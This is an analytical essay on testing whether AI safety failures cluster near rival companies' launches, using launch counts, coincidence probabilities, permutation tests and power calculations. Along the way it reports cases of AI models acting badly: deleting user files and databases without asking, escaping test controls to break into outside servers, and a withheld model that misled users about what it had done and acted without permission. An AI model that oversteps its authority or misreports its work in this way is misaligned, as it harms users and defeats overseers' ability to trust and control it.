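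With a two-week window, both failures count as near a rival launch, so neither belongs in cell *c*, the cell for failures away from rival launches. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days after Grok's prompt changed. The first of Anthropic's bugs appeared on August 5, the day OpenAI released two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and two days before GPT-5. Judging by the companies' explanations, the rival launches probably had nothing to do with either failure, but a researcher who had only the dates would count both in favor of the hypothesis, provided the study treats such changes as launches.

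Users reported failures in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even though its general release had been delayed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, OpenAI wrote that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening the model against attack. It then held back the general release for a few weeks at the US government's request. By mid-July, users were complaining that Sol had deleted their files without asking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026). One chief executive said he had lost nearly everything on his Mac, and a developer said Sol had erased a company's live database. The newspaper warned that these individual reports do not reliably show that the model was at fault.

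If the users are right, Sol counts against the view that safety failures come mainly from a lack of time. OpenAI had extra weeks, but the work it described concerned people who might misuse the model, such as hackers, and the complaints came from ordinary customers. OpenAI also knew of the danger already, since it had tested GPT-5.5 for accidental deletion in April. As with GPT-4o, what a company tests for seems to matter at least as much as how long it spends testing.

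The table excludes the best-known AI incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, and both companies briefly paused some of their work. These incidents do not count as safety failures here because no customer was using the systems being tested. A study of launches would therefore miss some of the most serious things AI systems did that year. Competition might well encourage careless internal testing, but rivals' launch dates would be a poor way to detect it.

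### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok's second scandal of 2025 is harder to classify. On July 8 the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X, the social network Musk also owns. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, late the following day.

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | xAI adds an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated |
| 7, late evening | xAI changes the code that feeds instructions to the bot on X |
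| 8 | Grok publishes antisemitic posts, and xAI starts removing them |
| 9 | xAI presents Grok 4 |
| 11 | Moonshot, a Chinese company, releases Kimi K2 |
| 12 | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

xAI blamed the code change of July 7, which it said was active for 16 hours and independent of the underlying language model. By its account, the change brought back old instructions that told the bot not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok then copied extremists. Musk put it more simply and said that Grok had been too eager to please.

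The case for a rush rests on the timing of Grok's posts, just before xAI launched Grok 4. Engineers preparing a flagship launch are busy and may let a careless change through. That is plausible, but the hypothesis concerns rivals' launches, and this one was xAI's own. xAI may have wanted to release Grok 4 before GPT-5, which people expected that summer, though no insider has said so. Kimi K2 came out three days after the posts, close enough to count as a nearby rival launch under almost any time window, but xAI is unlikely to have been racing it.

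xAI's account also leaves something out. Its engineers had deliberately added the instruction of July 6, and they removed it once the posts became news. A company that wants an edgier chatbot and gets one that praises Hitler has made a bad product decision, and it could have made the same decision in a month with no launches. The posts seem to belong with the failures that had no clear rival trigger, but with less confidence than Grok's episode in May.

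### The model that OpenAI withheld

On September 28, 2026, six days after the paired launches of Opus 5.5 and the smaller GPT-6 models, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

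Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* gives the fullest account of Jain's interview with The Wall Street Journal. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks alone, but it misled users about its actions more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It also started tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. Jain said that training a model to persist when it meets an obstacle makes it less lazy but also more likely to overstep.

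This would have been a safety regression if OpenAI had released the model. Because it did not, a list of launches omits GPT-6.1 Astra, and the two-by-two table has no cell for it. Leaving out withheld models can hide the effect of haste. Suppose developers finish 20 models near rivals' launches and 20 at other times, and haste leaves eight of the hurried models flawed, compared with four of the others. If the developers withhold five of the flawed models from the hurried group and release everything else, the list shows three failures in 15 launches near rivals and four in 20 at other times. Both rates are 20%.

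The withheld model may also return under another name. OpenAI expected to use GPT-6.1 Astra as the base for further training and later GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Five weeks later, an unconfirmed report in 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026) described tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which supposedly no longer exceeded its authority or hid what it did. A list of launches that went from 6 to 6.2 would omit the model that failed.

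Delays cause a milder form of this problem. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, the same week that Moonshot released Kimi K2, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. OpenAI released the model on August 5, the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A list of launches would therefore include the August release, which was close to a rival's, but miss the July delay, when OpenAI let a rival go first.

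Safety alone may not explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI was in serious trouble that week. It apologised on the same Monday for hacking Australian government websites in June. Mother Jones, which dates the Astra decision to Tuesday, reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. OpenAI's president was about to have lunch with Donald Trump and other AI executives. Patel (2026), in *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, adds that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into AI risks. That news came out around October 1, so it may not have influenced the decision.

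Florida was already accusing OpenAI of knowingly selling unsafe products. If OpenAI had released a model that its own tests had found more deceptive than the last one, it would have given the state's lawyers strong evidence. Someone at the company probably thought of this.

But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna despite intense scrutiny since July, so something about GPT-6.1 must have been different, and the obvious candidate is its two worse test results. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* points out that the decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company likes to present new products. The timing was a drawback, but a bearable one, since Sol and Luna were a week old and OpenAI said that more models would follow soon. Most likely, the tests gave OpenAI a reason to stop and the scrutiny made it easier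 to act on it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also reports both the test results and the growing scrutiny, without saying which mattered more.

Outside experts welcomed the decision but wanted more than OpenAI's own assurances. Fazl Barez of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, said such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have stopped the same model in a calmer month, or whether it has quietly released others that were just as bad. We know about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Companies have less reason to announce a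 withheld model when nobody is demanding proof that they are careful, so there are probably more such models than we know of.

### Incident databases and the press

A researcher looking for failures beyond the famous ones will probably turn to an incident database. The AI Incident Database lets anyone submit a report, usually a news article, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and group news stories. Both are useful for finding failures that critics have forgotten, but they don't record launches without failures. They can therefore add cases only to cells *a* and *c*, not to *b* and *d*.

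Incident databases also depend on what journalists choose to cover. The OECD has an entry for Gemini 2.5 Flash's worse safety scores. GPT-5.5's slightly weaker resistance to manipulation was the same kind of event, but it would get an entry only if a newspaper took an interest. When a chatbot gives one person terrible advice in private, there may be no article for anyone to submit.

The database's entry on Gemini's image generator contains 35 reports. In one of them, The Guardian's *'We definitely messed up'* (2024), the computer scientist Wendy Hall says that Google seems to have released the model before fully testing it because of its "competitive battle with OpenAI". She may be right, but she did not work at Google and was explaining a failure that had already happened. If a researcher uses such articles to decide which failures involved a rush, the critics' theory becomes part of the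 data used to test it. It would be safer to take the date and the description of the fault from the database and to look for evidence of pressure elsewhere, before knowing which launches failed.

Press attention can create a cluster by itself. Roughly,

recorded failure rate = true failure rate × chance that the press reports a failure

Suppose 10% of launches fail whether or not a rival launches at about the same time. If reporters cover 60% of the failures near a rival's launch and 30% of the others, the database will show failure rates of 6% and 3%. Failures will seem twice as common near rival launches only because reporters covered a larger share of them.

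A difference of that kind is likely, though nobody seems to have measured it for AI products. Two launches in one week attract extra scrutiny, and an embarrassing answer makes a better story when reporters can blame a race for it. Bard's telescope error might have received little attention if Microsoft had not been presenting Bing the next day. Counting articles instead of incidents makes the distortion worse, because one failure in a busy week can produce dozens of reports.

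The bias could occasionally run the other way, because a big launch can also push a small fault out of the news. Anthropic's bugs began in the week GPT-5 launched and attracted little attention except among people who use Claude for programming. A rival's launch probably brings more coverage to serious or funny failures and less to dull ones. Databases contain mostly serious and funny failures, so they are more likely to exaggerate the link between rival launches and failures than to hide it.

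## How often launches coincide by chance, and how many cases a test needs

If rivals launch something nearly every week, a launch in the same week as a failure is not suspicious. The base rate, or how often a launch would fall inside the window by chance, depends on the number of launches. Published counts of launches disagree, mostly because they include different things.

### Counting launches

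Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) shows the steepest rise in launch frequency. This automatically generated report uses one website's list of public language models from ten developers. The list leaves out fine-tuned versions, research checkpoints and models for images, sound or video. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts only the flagship text and reasoning models of seven developers, and treats a family of models released on the same day as one launch. The gaps between launches in that count are about twice as long or more, but they shrank too.

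Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using a list from the research group Epoch AI, found that the number of "notable" models fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, by attracting many citations or over a million monthly users, by being historically significant, or by costing more than a million dollars to develop. Some of these models never reached the public, so the list is a poor count of product launches, though a reasonable one of important research. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models, so the count for the latest year may be too low.

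Epoch AI also publishes a table of model releases for its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The table is the best source here because it lists the developer and day of each release. It covers only models that Epoch AI has scored, so it omits Bard, Gemini's image generator and the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

| Average days between launches | What it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
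|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable | Public language models, ten developers | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to July) |
| Segreto | Flagship models, seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to mid-July) |
| Stanford HAI | Notable models, worldwide | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.8 | |
| Epoch AI | Launch days of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 46 | 20 | 13 | 12 (to mid-August) |

A count of releases can depend more on the rule for what to include than on the number of companies. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists 375 releases by four companies between June 2018 and May 2026, while Keenable's source lists 223 by ten developers over almost the same period. The pace was at least as fast later in 2026. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta by November 18, about one a week, with 12 of them in the last six weeks.

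Chinese developers add many more launches. Ten of them released 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported in 聯合新聞網's *不聽美企喊放慢？*. Nikkei included image and voice models but excluded products built on another company's model. NDTV put the American total for the same month at 10 to 12 or more, including variants of the same model. If a test combined these counts, it would have a launch nearly every day, and every failure would fall near one.

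Part of the increase comes from new companies joining the market, as Segreto points out, but individual developers have also sped up. OpenAI's average gap between flagship models fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in the first half of 2026.

### The chance of a coincidence

Suppose that rivals launch at random, once every *g* days on average, and that the window is *w* days long in total. Divide the window into *n* short slices. Each slice contains a rival launch with a probability of about *w*/(*ng*), so the chance that all of them are empty is

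(1 − *w*/(*ng*))ⁿ

As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−*w*/*g*). The chance of at least one rival launch in the window is therefore

1 − exp(−*w*/*g*)

A 7-day window covers the day of the launch and three days on either side, and a 15-day window covers a week on either side. With Keenable's gaps for 2023 and 2025, rounded to 17 and 4 days, the formula gives these results:

| Average gap | Window | Chance that one launch is near another | Chance that four out of four are |
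|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 7 days | 34% | 0.013 |
| 17 days | 15 days | 59% | 0.12 |
| 4 days | 7 days | 83% | 0.47 |
| 4 days | 15 days | 98% | 0.91 |

The last column is the third column raised to the fourth power. At the 2025 pace of launches, four failures would all fall within a week of a launch about nine times in ten, even if rivals had no influence on any of them.

These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the ten developers on Keenable's list include the company whose launch is in question, and a company isn't its own rival. Epoch AI's dates allow a fairer count. For a launch by OpenAI, with only Anthropic and Google as rivals, the chances are much lower:

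| Year | Rival launch days | Average gap | 7-day window | 15-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 73 days | 9% | 19% |
| 2024 | 10 | 37 days | 17% | 34% |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 days | 29% | 52% |
| 2026, to August 13 | 13 | 17 days | 33% | 58% |

With two rivals, a coincidence was about as likely in 2026 as Keenable's figures imply for 2023. Counting every other developer in Epoch AI's table as a rival raises the number of rival launch days in 2025 from 18 to 39, and the chance that a 15-day window contains one from 52% to 80%. A study therefore has to name the rivals before anyone looks at the failures. Otherwise, a critic who finds no Google launch near a failure can usually find one by another developer, such as Alibaba.

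A stricter test could count only launches that gave a rival the most capable model in the world, which seem most likely to cause alarm. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. If such launches came every 49 days, a 15-day window would contain one 26% of the time. That is low enough for a failure close to a launch to be some evidence of a link, but the stricter test would exclude most of the launches that critics mention.

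### Four cases that critics chose

It would be wrong to read the first figure in the four-case column, 0.013, as a significant p-value, even if all four famous failures did fall inside a 7-day window, which depends on the dates one uses. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and scientists often treat one below 0.05 as significant.

The calculation assumes that whoever picked the four cases didn't know whether a rival launch was near, but critics picked them partly because one was. Suppose that 12 products failed while rivals launched at their 2023 pace, and that the launches had no effect on the failures. There would still be a 62% chance that at least four of the 12 failures fell inside a 7-day window of a rival's launch. A critic who wrote about only those four could then report odds of 77 to 1 against coincidence.

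The figure also uses the wrong gap for half the cases. Bard and Bing Chat came out in 2023, but Gemini's image generator and GPT-4o came out in 2024, when Keenable's average gap was 6.6 days. Using the right gap for each year raises the probability from 0.013 to 0.047. Bard and Bing were also part of a single competitive episode, and counting them once raises the probability to 0.14. The evidence is therefore weak even before allowing for how critics chose the cases.

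### Event coincidence analysis

Climate researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether floods cause epidemics, since a country with many floods will have some just before an outbreak by chance. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that computes two rates using only the dates of the two kinds of event. The precursor rate is the share of outbreaks that followed a flood within the window, and the trigger rate is the share of floods that an outbreak followed within the window. In the paper's records from 1950 to 2009, about 20% of epidemics came within a month after a flood in the same country, and about 7% of floods had an epidemic in the following month. Both rates were higher than chance would produce.

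The two rates differ because floods were three times as common as epidemics. Critics of AI companies usually offer something like the precursor rate, which is the share of failures with a rival launch nearby. The trigger rate would be the share of rival launches that a failure followed. Neither rate counts successful launches, so a study of AI products would also need the share of successful launches with a rival launch nearby.

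Donges and colleagues also allow for a window on both sides of an event, which a study of AI launches requires. In their formula, if *N* rival launches occur at random in *T* days, the chance that at least one falls in the window is 1 − (1 − *w*/*T*)^*N*. This is nearly the same as the exponential formula when *N* is large. The number of coincidences then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of weighted coin tosses. *CoinCalc* (2016), a free package for the programming language R, carries out many of these calculations.

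Epoch AI's dates can show, in a small example, whether launches coincide, but not whether launches close to a rival's have safety failures more often. From January 2025 to August 13, 2026 (590 days), OpenAI launched models on 16 days, and Anthropic and Google launched on 31 days between them. For a 15-day window, the chance that a given OpenAI launch is near a rival's is 1 − (1 − 15/590)³¹, or 55%, so about nine of the 16 should be near one by chance. The actual count was 12. The probability of 12 or more is about 0.09, which is suggestive but not significant. For a 7-day window, the expected count was five and the actual count was seven, with a p-value of about 0.2.

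The binomial calculation works only if the launches under study are much further apart than the window is long. Donges and colleagues recommend computer simulation when launches are closer together, as some of OpenAI's are. OpenAI launched products on April 14 and 16, 2025, just before Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on August 5 and 7, around Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In each case, one rival launch produced two coincidences. Counting each pair once leaves 10 coincidences out of 14 and raises the p-value to about 0.17.

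### Conferences, weekdays and holidays

A more serious weakness is the assumption that companies launch at random. The 47 launch days of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since the start of 2025 include no Saturday or Sunday, and 35 of them were Tuesdays or Thursdays. An even spread over the working week would have put about 19 on those two days. The three companies also pause launches at about the same time. Epoch AI's table lists no model released by any of them between December 18 and January 20 in the three winters since 2023. Google saves announcements for its conference in May, and OpenAI for its own in the autumn.

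Companies' habit of launching on particular weekdays, such as Tuesday or Thursday, makes same-day launches more likely but hardly affects a 7-day window, because any seven consecutive days include each weekday exactly once. Busy and quiet seasons matter more, because they bring companies' launches together even if no company is reacting to another. Donges and colleagues faced the same problem when testing whether floods trigger epidemics. They found significant coincidences up to three months after a flood and again at around a year, and they warn that rainy seasons could explain the later ones. Floods and tropical diseases both come with the rain, so a flood in one rainy season may appear to cause an epidemic in the next.

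Companies also choose dates with rivals in mind. Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026) quotes Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner, who says that AI laboratories time releases to keep their market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. He is an outside analyst, but the launches 15 minutes apart in February 2026 suggest he is right at least sometimes. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released its new flagship on 9 November, OpenAI followed on the 17th, and Google released models on the 10th, 12th and 18th.

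When companies time their launches deliberately in this way, more launches coincide than the formula for random timing predicts, but this doesn't cause more failures if the products are ready. Finding that launches cluster would therefore support at most the first stages of the causal chain, and only if the companies had moved their launches earlier.

### Shuffling dates within a quarter

A permutation test accounts for most of these patterns without a formula for them. The researcher moves each launch to a random weekday in the same quarter of the same year, counts the coincidences again, and repeats this thousands of times. This keeps the number of launches in each quarter the same. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as many coincidences as the real calendar.

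For OpenAI's 16 launch days, the effect of shuffling depends on how much of each quarter lay within a week of a launch by Anthropic or Google:

| Quarter | Weekdays near a rival launch | OpenAI's launch days | How many were near |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 78% | 2 | 2 |
| April–June 2025 | 88% | 3 | 3 |
| July–September 2025 | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| October–December 2025 | 62% | 3 | 2 |
| January–March 2026 | 52% | 3 | 2 |
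| April–June 2026 | 75% | 2 | 1 |
| July 1–August 13, 2026 | 78% | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each share by the number of launches and summing gives 10.5 expected coincidences, compared with 8.8 under the random formula. The actual number was 12, and the p-value is now about 0.3. Much of the apparent clustering arose because OpenAI launched in the same busy months as its rivals and, like them, never at a weekend. The rest comes mainly from the two launches of August 2025, in a quarter when the other two companies had unusually few launches.

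This version still treats the exact day as random, so it can't allow for a conference on a fixed date. A better test of the commercial-pressure hypothesis itself keeps each launch on its real date and shuffles the failures at random among launches in the same quarter. For each shuffle, the researcher calculates how far the failure rate near rival launches exceeds the rate elsewhere. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, failures are associated with rival launches. The conferences, holidays and deliberate timing are the same in every shuffle, so they cannot create a difference on their own.

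For example, a quarter might have five launches, three of them near a rival's, and one failure. Shuffling would put the failure near a rival launch three times out of five, so finding it there would not be surprising. If all five launches were near a rival's, shuffling would always put the failure near one, and the quarter would add nothing to the test. In the spring of 2025, 88% of weekdays were within a week of a launch by Anthropic or Google. A failure near a rival launch that spring is therefore almost no evidence of clustering, while one in the following quarter would be much stronger evidence.

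Shuffling can't correct for the extra press attention that paired launches get, so the test could still show a difference that comes from the reporting.

### How many launches a test needs

Small studies of rare failures can easily miss a large effect. Suppose four of 12 launches near a rival's launch had a safety failure, compared with one of 12 other launches. The failure rates are 33% and 8%, and the odds ratio is 5.5, but the difference is not statistically significant (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.32).

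Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small two-by-two tables, holds the total at five failures and calculates how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly between the two groups. There are 42,504 ways to choose which five of the 24 launches fail. In 5,940 of them, the first group has four failures and the second has one, and in 792 the first group has all five. Together these make up 15.8% of the possibilities. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the p-value is about 0.32. With only five failures, the result would be significant only if all five fell in one group (p = 0.04). Even a study twice as large with the same failure rates, eight out of 24 against two out of 24, would give a p-value of 0.07.

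A researcher can work out beforehand how many launches a study needs. The answer depends on the failure rates one hopes to tell apart and on the study's power, which is the chance that it detects a real difference of that size. If 15% of launches near a rival's fail and 5% of the others do, the number needed in each group for 80% power, at the usual 0.05 threshold, is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.15 − 0.05)²

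This comes to 137, where the 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power. A more exact version gives 140, and Fisher's test, which is more conservative, would need about 160. The failure rates are invented. Still, if a rival's launch tripled the risk of failure, that would be a big effect by most standards, and detecting it would take about 280 launches.

Epoch AI's table has 73 launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from 2023 to mid-August 2026. If half of them were near a rival's, a study of all 73 would detect that tripling less than a third of the time. To reach 80% power with so few launches, the failure rates would have to be about 30% for launches near a rival's and 5% for the rest. A study of this size that finds no effect should therefore give the companies little reassurance, because it would probably miss a tripling of the risk.

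A researcher could reach 280 launches by including more companies, smaller models or older releases. GovAI's list is already long enough, but it goes back to 2018, before chatbots had a mass market, and a little-known model from that year is weak evidence about the pressure on OpenAI in 2024. Including more companies also makes rival launches more frequent, which leaves fewer launches with no rival launch nearby to use as a comparison. If 80% of launches were near a rival's, the study would need about 470 launches in total, because the small comparison group would limit its precision.

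Waiting for more launches may not help much either. If launches come every four days on average, only about 2% would have no other launch within a 15-day window. At the 2025 rate of 84 launches a year, a test would gain about two comparison launches each year.

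## How the choice of dates changes the result

A test for clustering needs one date for each failure and one for each rival launch. But most products reach the public in stages, and so does news of their faults. For Bing Chat, a researcher could justify choosing dates more than two years apart.

| Possible date for the failure | Bing Chat |
|---|---|
| The flaw enters the model in training | Unknown, but by November 23, 2022, if the forum complaint is genuine and concerned the same model |
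| The company fixes the release date | Unknown, but before it mailed invitations to the launch event |
| Announcement | February 7, 2023 |
| Limited release | Late 2020 in India, or the preview of February 7, 2023 |
| General release | Mid-March 2023 |
| First complaint | November 23, 2022 |
| First press report | Mid-February 2023 |
| The company's admission | By February 21, 2023 |

Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president, admitted in a blog post quoted by Mollman that very long chats could produce answers "in a tone that we did not intend".

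The day the company set its release date matters most for the commercial-pressure hypothesis, because a rival can shorten testing only by affecting the schedule. Outsiders seldom know that day, but they can sometimes narrow it down. For example, OpenAI's preparedness team agreed on a fallback plan for GPT-4o in April 2024 because it expected little time for testing, so the company's leaders had probably already chosen a release date in May.

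The day a flaw entered a model is usually harder to find. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 after weeks in which, his lawyers allege, GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. In the complaint, his lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project blame the model's rushed launch in May 2024. But they also say the change in his conversations coincided with later updates, and they list updates in November 2024, January 2025 and the following months. Each of these dates has different rival launches around it.

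Even a general release can have several dates. GovAI found that 11% of the releases on its list reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all. Developers in Europe got access to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on the same day as Americans, but the web app arrived there 71 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 and added it to ChatGPT in May, shortly before Google's annual conference (BGR, 2025). Depending on which release date a researcher uses, GPT-4.1 could fall near Google's April launch, its May conference or, if both dates count, both.

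The rival's launch has its own set of dates. For Google's announcement of Bard on February 6, 2023, the rival was the new Bing:

| Possible date for the new Bing | Distance from Bard's announcement |
|---|---|
| Rumour, January 3 | 34 days before |
| Invitations, the week before the event | Up to a week before |
| Announcement, February 7 | 1 day after |
| Open to almost everyone, mid-March | More than five weeks after |

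The rumour came from The Information, a technology news site. The Hindu's *Microsoft aims for AI-powered version of Bing* (2023) relayed the site's report that Microsoft could launch the product before the end of March. Warren's *Microsoft announces surprise event for Tuesday with Bing ChatGPT expected* is the source for the invitations.

The choice of date also determines which company counts as having gone first. BGR's *Microsoft Announces Surprise Event For Tomorrow, One Day Before Google's AI Event* (2023) put Microsoft a day ahead of Google by comparing Microsoft's event with the AI event Google had scheduled for February 8. A researcher who used the announcement of Bard as Google's date would put Microsoft a day behind.

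### Four cases under three rules

The next table applies three plausible rules to the famous cases:

- **Rule A:** a rival launched in the 14 days before the release.
- **Rule B:** a rival launched within 7 days of the release, before or after.
- **Rule C:** the first public report of the failure came within 14 days of a rival launch.

"Release" here means the first day members of the public could sign up for or use the product, excluding the Indian trial of Sydney. A rival launch is the announcement of a comparable product by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft and OpenAI don't count as each other's rivals because they were partners. GPT-4o has two rows because critics cite both its launch and its 2025 update.

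| Case and release date | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 21, 2023 | Yes (GPT-4, 7 days before) | Yes (GPT-4) | Yes (Bing, 1 day before the report) |
| Bing Chat, February 7, 2023 | Yes (Bard, 1 day before) | Yes (Bard) | Yes (Bard, under two weeks before the report) |
| Gemini's image generator, about February 1, 2024 | No | No | Yes (Sora, about a week before the report) |
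| GPT-4o launch, May 13, 2024 | No | Yes (Google's conference, 1 day after) | No |
| GPT-4o update, April 25, 2025 | Yes (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 days before) | No | Yes (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Only Bard and Bing Chat count as matches under every rule. Using the 2024 launch as the GPT-4o case gives two matches out of four under rule A and three under rule B. Using the 2025 update gives three under rule A, two under rule B and all four under rule C. Rules A and B cover almost the same number of days, 14 and 15, so neither is much more lenient. They differ because rule A doesn't count Google's conference, which came a day after GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash falls one day outside rule B's window.

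Rule C produces the most matches and is the least relevant to the hypothesis. It links Gemini's image generator to Sora, which OpenAI announced two weeks after the generator went live. For Bard, it uses the telescope error, which Reuters reported 41 days before Bard opened to the public.

Keeping the same rule but choosing another reasonable date can also reverse the answer:

| Case | Rule | Change of date | Answer |
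|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | A | Use its announcement, not its public opening | Yes becomes no |
| Bing Chat | A and B | Use the day Bard opened to the public, not its announcement | Yes becomes no |
| Gemini's image generator | B | Use February 8, when Google renamed Bard as Gemini | No becomes yes |
| GPT-4o launch | B | Use the day Google's competing voice assistant became available, not its demonstration | Yes becomes no |
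| GPT-4o launch | C | Use Michael Lines' crisis in March 2025, not the first lawsuit | No becomes yes |
| GPT-4o update | B | Use April 24, when OpenAI began sending it out | No becomes yes |

Every case counts as close to a competing launch under some choices of date but not others. Gemini 2.5 Flash came out seven days before OpenAI started distributing the GPT-4o update, which counts as close, but eight days before it finished, which does not. Lines' crisis came within days of the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that coincidence can't help explain why OpenAI chose a launch date ten months earlier.

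### Reacting to a launch and pre-empting one

A developer can react to a rival's launch or try to get ahead of one it expects. Rule A counts only reactions, so it excludes GPT-4o's launch, which has the best evidence that a rival influenced the date. It correctly includes Bing Chat's launch, but for the wrong reason. Microsoft had mailed its invitations before Google announced Bard, so it cannot have called the event in response. 9to5Google's *Following Google’s Bard reveal, Microsoft confirms February 7 event* reports that Microsoft publicly confirmed the event within minutes of Google's news, so the public dates alone make it look like a reaction. If Warren's earlier sources are right, Microsoft was pre-empting a launch it expected.

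A fair test therefore has to include some launches that came later. But looking 14 days ahead as well as 14 days back doubles the window. With Google and Anthropic as the rivals and Epoch AI's launch dates, the chance that an OpenAI release would match at random rises from 17% to 32% for 2023 and from 50% to 75% for 2025. The chance does not quite double in a crowded year because many releases already have a match on one side.

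One way to reduce this problem is to count a later launch only if the developer could have foreseen it. Google's 2024 conference clearly counts, since its date was public. The new Bing also counts, because Google could foresee that rival launch when it announced Bard. Sora does not count, because there is no evidence that Google knew about it in time.

This restriction works less well now that people discuss almost every big model before its release. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* reports that a few accounts on X publish leaks, which larger accounts repeat and embellish. In August 2026, these accounts spread speculation that Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September. But Axios warns that the rumours are sometimes wrong, and some people waiting for OpenAI's Astra used numerology to guess its release date. If any rumour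 counts as foresight, a researcher can classify nearly every later launch as foreseen.

A vague rumour is a poor guide to when a company expected a rival's launch, even if the rumour is correct. From January 3, 2023, Google could have read that a ChatGPT-based Bing might arrive by the end of March, so anything Google released in those three months could be counted as an attempt to launch first. It would be safer to require an invitation, a conference date or a press report that names a particular week, published before the developer's own release. This rule would miss cases in which a company had private information, but a researcher could apply it in the same way to every launch, including the successful ones.

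Google's annual conference allows another check. If OpenAI habitually pre-empts Google, its launches should cluster just before the conference each year. BGR saw no sign of a special OpenAI event on the eve of the 2025 conference, although OpenAI had made several announcements in the preceding week. Whether those announcements count as a second attempt to upstage Google depends, again, on how many days before the conference are included.

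### How a few choices become hundreds of tests

Suppose that an OpenAI product failed in 2025 for reasons unconnected with rivals. With a 7-day window and only Google and Anthropic as rivals, the chance that its release date matched a launch was about 29%. Now let a critic choose among the announcement, the general release and the first press report, and suppose that these are far enough apart for the windows not to overlap. The chance that at least one of them matches is

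1 − (1 − 0.29)³ = 64%

If the critic picks the most striking date for each of four unrelated failures, the chance that all four match a launch rises from 0.7% to 17%. Someone telling a story about a race would naturally choose dates this way.

Eight possible dates for the failure and four for the rival launch make 32 pairs. With three window lengths, two rules about direction and two lists of rivals, there are 32 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 384 possible tests. Many of them overlap and some need dates that nobody has, so they give far fewer than 384 independent chances of a false result. But even a handful of choices can meaningfully raise the risk of one.

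Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much flexibility in analysis raises the false positive rate by generating 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect. A single planned test at the usual 0.05 threshold would give a false positive 5% of the time. Letting the researcher use either of two outcome measures, or their average, raised this to 9.5%. When the researcher could also add participants after a non-significant result, adjust for gender and drop one of three experimental groups, the rate was 60.7%.

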